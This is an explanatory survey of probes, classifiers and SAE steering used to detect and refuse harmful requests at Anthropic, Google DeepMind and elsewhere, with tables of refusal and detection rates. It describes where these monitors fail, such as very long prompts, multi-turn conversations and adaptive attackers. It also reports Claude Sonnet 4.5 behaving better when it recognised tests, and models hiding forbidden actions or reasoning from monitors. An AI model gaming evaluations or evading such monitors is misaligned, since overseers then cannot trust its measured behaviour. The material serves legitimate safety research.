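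Averaging the probe's score with the classifier's worked better than using either alone. It also worked better than combining two language-model classifiers, whose scores correlated more closely with each other than the probe's did with the classifier's. Activations thus seem to provide information that a classifier does not get from the text, even though all three detectors learned from the same kind of data.

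Cunningham and colleagues ran the finished system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's production traffic in December 2025. The table compares it with their earlier designs.

| Design | Computing cost, relative to the older system | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older system, with separate classifiers for input and output | 100% | 0.073% |
| One larger classifier on every exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
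| A small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| A probe, then the probe and a classifier together | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier. Its main contribution was to reduce computation by a factor of about 40 compared with running one large classifier on everything. Cunningham and colleagues also emphasise that refusals fell from the original 0.38% to 0.05%. Most of that fall can't be due to the probe, because their own version of the older system refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

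In about 1,700 hours of adversarial testing, people found one serious weakness in the final system. This was the lowest rate per attempt of the four designs, but the two intermediate designs had only two and five, so the counts are too small to rank these three designs reliably.

Even a refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million queries. If 1 query in 10,000 were harmful, at most 100 of those refusals could be correct.

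### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied how well probes work on unfamiliar kinds of input. Their probes used the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because security professionals and students ask about many of the same things as attackers, such as how a well-known breach happened.

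The training examples were all short and included harmful and harmless security requests, ordinary coding and chat traffic, and multi-turn conversations. The tests also included prompts of up to about a million tokens, so they measured whether a probe trained on short text still worked on very long text.

A plain linear probe did not, because it averages its score over all the tokens. Suppose 100 tokens score 10 and the rest score −1. The average is 4.5 in a prompt of 200 tokens, but about −1 in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, almost the same as for a prompt with nothing harmful in it.

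Taking the highest score instead of the average solves this problem, but a long prompt has many more tokens, so one of them is more likely to get a high score by chance. Kramár and colleagues therefore compute a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and use the highest of these averages. The table compares this design with two simpler probes and with Gemini 2.5 Flash instructed to classify the requests itself.

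| Test | Average over all tokens | Highest-scoring tokens | Highest ten-token window | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts wrongly flagged | 1.05% | 1.88% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary very long prompts wrongly flagged | 0.5% | 43.97% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 11.41% | 17.45% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Short harmful requests missed | 13.69% | 8.35% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
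| Very long harmful prompts missed | 99.13% | 0.0% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Conversations that become harmful missed | 63.32% | 2.70% | 26.25% | 13.51% |

The window design largely solved the problem of long prompts. Training a probe on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Harmful conversations remained difficult to detect, and Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them.

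On their overall measure, which gives most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic, one of their probes had an error of 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It beat only the smaller Flash Lite, at 3.71%. These results contradict their claim that the probe outperforms every language model they tested. The probes do cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models.

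The window probe raises too many false alarms to be the only basis for refusing requests. If 1 request in 10,000 were harmful, a false-alarm rate of 0.7% would produce about 7,000 false alarms and 91 correct alarms per million requests, so only about 1.3% of alarms would be correct.

Kramár and colleagues also combined the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their system uses the probe's decision when the score is very low or very high, and sends the uncertain cases to Flash. With about 8% of requests going to Flash, the system had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. They also report a combination that had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error overlap, so the saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy. Google has since used these findings to deploy probes in Gemini.

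### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results from a comparison of sparse autoencoder (SAE) classifiers and plain probes on detecting harmful intent. The team had expected the SAE classifiers to cope better with unfamiliar data, because a classifier that uses only a few readable features should be easier to check, and researchers could leave out features that respond to phrasing instead of harm. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that this prediction "by and large seems to have been false". SAEs also did poorly at helping to remove knowledge from models.

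A plain probe has a built-in advantage in such a comparison. An SAE reconstructs an activation x as x̂ and leaves an error e = x − x̂, so a probe's reading has two parts:

w · x = w · x̂ + w · e

A classifier that uses only SAE features misses any information about harm in the reconstruction error e. It misses more if it is limited to a few features.

The SAEs may not have been good enough. Yeo and colleagues found that an SAE trained on a base model captured Gemma's refusal direction much better after further training on chat data, so some failures may come from the choice of training text. But a better SAE might only match a plain probe, which is simpler and needs less compute.

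A stronger defence is that SAEs are useful for a different task, discovering things researchers did not expect. Nanda and colleagues accept this, and OpenAI found the "toxic persona" feature this way, without training a probe for it. Detecting harmful intent is an unfavourable test for SAEs because researchers already have plenty of labelled examples to train probes on.

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an outside summary of the field, similarly concludes that feature maps generally failed to beat simpler methods in practical uses such as lie detection. It adds that different teams obtained different maps of the same model, which is a problem for discovery too.

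### A useful detector may explain nothing

These probes don't necessarily use the same information the model uses to refuse. Anthropic trained its probe to reproduce another classifier's labels, which did not depend on whether Claude would have refused. The probe might combine a signal for harm with signals for chemistry, step-by-step instructions and an insistent user. It also doesn't identify a single place where the model represents harm, since its accuracy fell when it could read fewer layers.

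This is acceptable for monitoring if the probe reliably selects the exchanges that need checking. It can even be an advantage, because a monitor can use activations to detect harmful tasks that the model fails to refuse. The experiments with tools showed that activations can differ between harmful and harmless tasks even in a model that rarely refuses.

Researchers cannot tell from good results on familiar data when a detector will fail. The plain Gemini probe detected 86% of short harmful requests but less than 1% of very long ones, and Latent Guard also did much worse on unfamiliar datasets. The Gemini probe failed because of its averaging step, not because information was missing from the model, so researchers could find and fix the problem without learning anything about what makes Gemini refuse requests.

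### Steering towards refusal

Researchers can also use SAE features to steer a model's replies. The aim is the same as in Yu and colleagues' training of circuit neurons, to strengthen refusal with little damage to other abilities, but steering leaves the weights unchanged. *REINS* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, August 2026) compares its own steering method with three earlier ones.

The test set contains 900 harmful requests, each presented as part of a plausible task and paired with a harmless counterpart. The model, Qwen3.5-4B-Base, has had no safety training. Before steering, it gave harmful replies 90.3% of the time, partly because the researchers had revised the requests until it answered most of them.

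| Method | Harmful replies | Refusals | Broken output | MMLU-Pro score | GPQA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 90.3% | 3.7% | 0.3% | 50.0% | 40.0% |
| Refusal-SAE | 65.0% | 2.3% | 19.0% | 48.0% | 40.0% |
| SAE-SSV | 78.4% | 5.0% | 2.3% | 48.0% | 38.7% |
| CorrSteer | 43.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% | 46.3% | 42.0% |
| REINS | 26.3% | 63.7% | 2.7% | 45.4% | 35.1% |
| REINS with a gate | 26.7% | 62.7% | 2.3% | 49.9% | 40.0% |

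MMLU-Pro and GPQA are tests of knowledge and reasoning. The remaining replies were safe but were not explicit refusals.

Refusal-SAE strengthens features associated with refusal. It reduced harmful replies by 25 percentage points, but the model refused less often than before. Much of the reduction came from broken output, which would look like success if only harmful replies were counted. CorrSteer selects features by correlation and needs examples of the model refusing without help, which are scarce in a base model. Ding and colleagues adapted all three earlier methods to their own SAEs and setting, so these figures may not reflect the methods' best performance.

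REINS is based on the idea that strengthening refusal may fail when other features still support a harmful answer. For each prompt, it lets the model begin an ordinary reply and estimates how much each feature contributes to that opening. The estimate multiplies a feature's activity by the effect a small change in the feature would have on the opening. REINS then zeroes the features with the largest contributions while the model writes a new reply, with adjustments to avoid features for general fluency or formatting.

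REINS also strengthens a fixed set of refusal features. It scores each candidate by

Δ = mean on refusals − max(mean on ordinary answers, mean on harmful answers)

A feature that averages 3.0 on refusals, 2.8 on ordinary answers and 0.5 on harmful ones scores only 0.2, because it mostly reflects the way assistants write. A feature that averages 2.0, 0.1 and 0.2 on the same three kinds of reply scores 1.8. The researchers add the selected features only during the first few tokens of the reply.

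Suppressing the harmful features alone reduced harmful replies, but it mostly produced safe replies that weren't refusals. Strengthening the refusal features alone increased refusals but left many harmful replies. This fits the evidence that chat models represent harm and refusal in partly separate ways.

REINS lowered both ability scores by nearly five points when it was applied to every prompt, and it made the model refuse more of the harmless counterparts. The gated version steers only when a prompt's average features resemble those of known harmful prompts. It kept the ability scores almost at their original level and over-refusal close to the unsteered model's, while reducing harmful replies nearly as much as steering on every prompt. The gate, like the probes at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, is a detector that uses little compute and limits when the system takes a step with greater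 drawbacks.

It's less clear that steering improves the model's judgement. The refusal features come from four fixed refusal answers, and in the published example, steering changed the opening of a reply from "To execute this strategy effectively" to "I cannot assist with". REINS may therefore mainly make a base model open with a refusal, while the gate determines when it does so.

The same example concerns money laundering, but some of the suppressed features are labelled as being about drug sourcing or looking up private addresses. Ding and colleagues take this as evidence that the features support harmful answers in general rather than react to keywords, but inaccurate labels would explain the mismatch just as well.

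### Two laboratories change their priorities

Google DeepMind's results with SAEs contributed to a broader change of direction, which Nanda and colleagues announced in December 2025. Their team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on problems more directly connected to the safety of advanced AI. They judged that near-complete reverse-engineering was still far out of reach and that the field's useful results had come from a very incomplete understanding of models.

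They also thought they had measured progress badly. They had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstruct activations with few features, but could not say what a given improvement meant in practice. They now recommend testing each project on a "proxy task", a measurable problem where success would be evidence of progress towards the real goal. They also recommend trying simple methods such as prompting, probes and steering first, and developing new ones only if these fail.

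Their leading example is Anthropic's assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had fallen to 0%, apparently because it recognised the tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. They did not need a full account of how Claude recognises a test to do this. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, Nanda (2025) notes that simple steering worked better here than more complex methods.

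Anthropic announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had long focused mainly on understanding models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. The team now favours work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with new research that describes a model's thinking at different levels of abstraction.

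One of Lindsey's reasons is the growing need to investigate real misconduct, such as the cybersecurity incidents and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Another is that written reasoning may become a less reliable guide to what a model is doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If more of the reasoning happens only in the activations, monitors will have to read the activations.

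### The case for full reverse-engineering

Nanda and colleagues don't rule out that the older aim could succeed with more time, and they don't ask others to abandon it. One commenter on their post argued that major discoveries often come from curiosity, and that Newton or Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories. On this view, demanding measurable results within a few years would exclude the work most likely to produce a real science of AI. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from small improvements, and that these could greatly reduce the risk from AI.

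Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* describes what developers could do if they fully understood a model. They could explain exactly why it behaved strangely, weaken the parts responsible for deception, and supervise it after deployment through a near-perfect reading of its internal activity. By contrast, a probe detects only what its labels cover, and nobody can be sure it will work on a new kind of input.

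Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, has since argued that this goal may be closer than researchers thought. In a passage quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *I Can See Everything*, he says researchers largely misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. A preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately and estimated that roughly 90% have one main function. If this is right, the superposition hypothesis that motivated SAEs is much less important than it seemed, and researchers could often study neurons directly.

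Mowshowitz considers this work important but rejects the claim that interpretability will soon be solved. Hyperdimensional also warns that Cammarata may be wrong, or right about neurons but wrong about what that implies. A readable neuron is only one part of an explanation, and Prakash and colleagues needed more than 2,500 SAE features to account for refusal in the small model Gemma 2 2B. To explain a refusal, researchers would still have to show how the many parts work together, including through attention.
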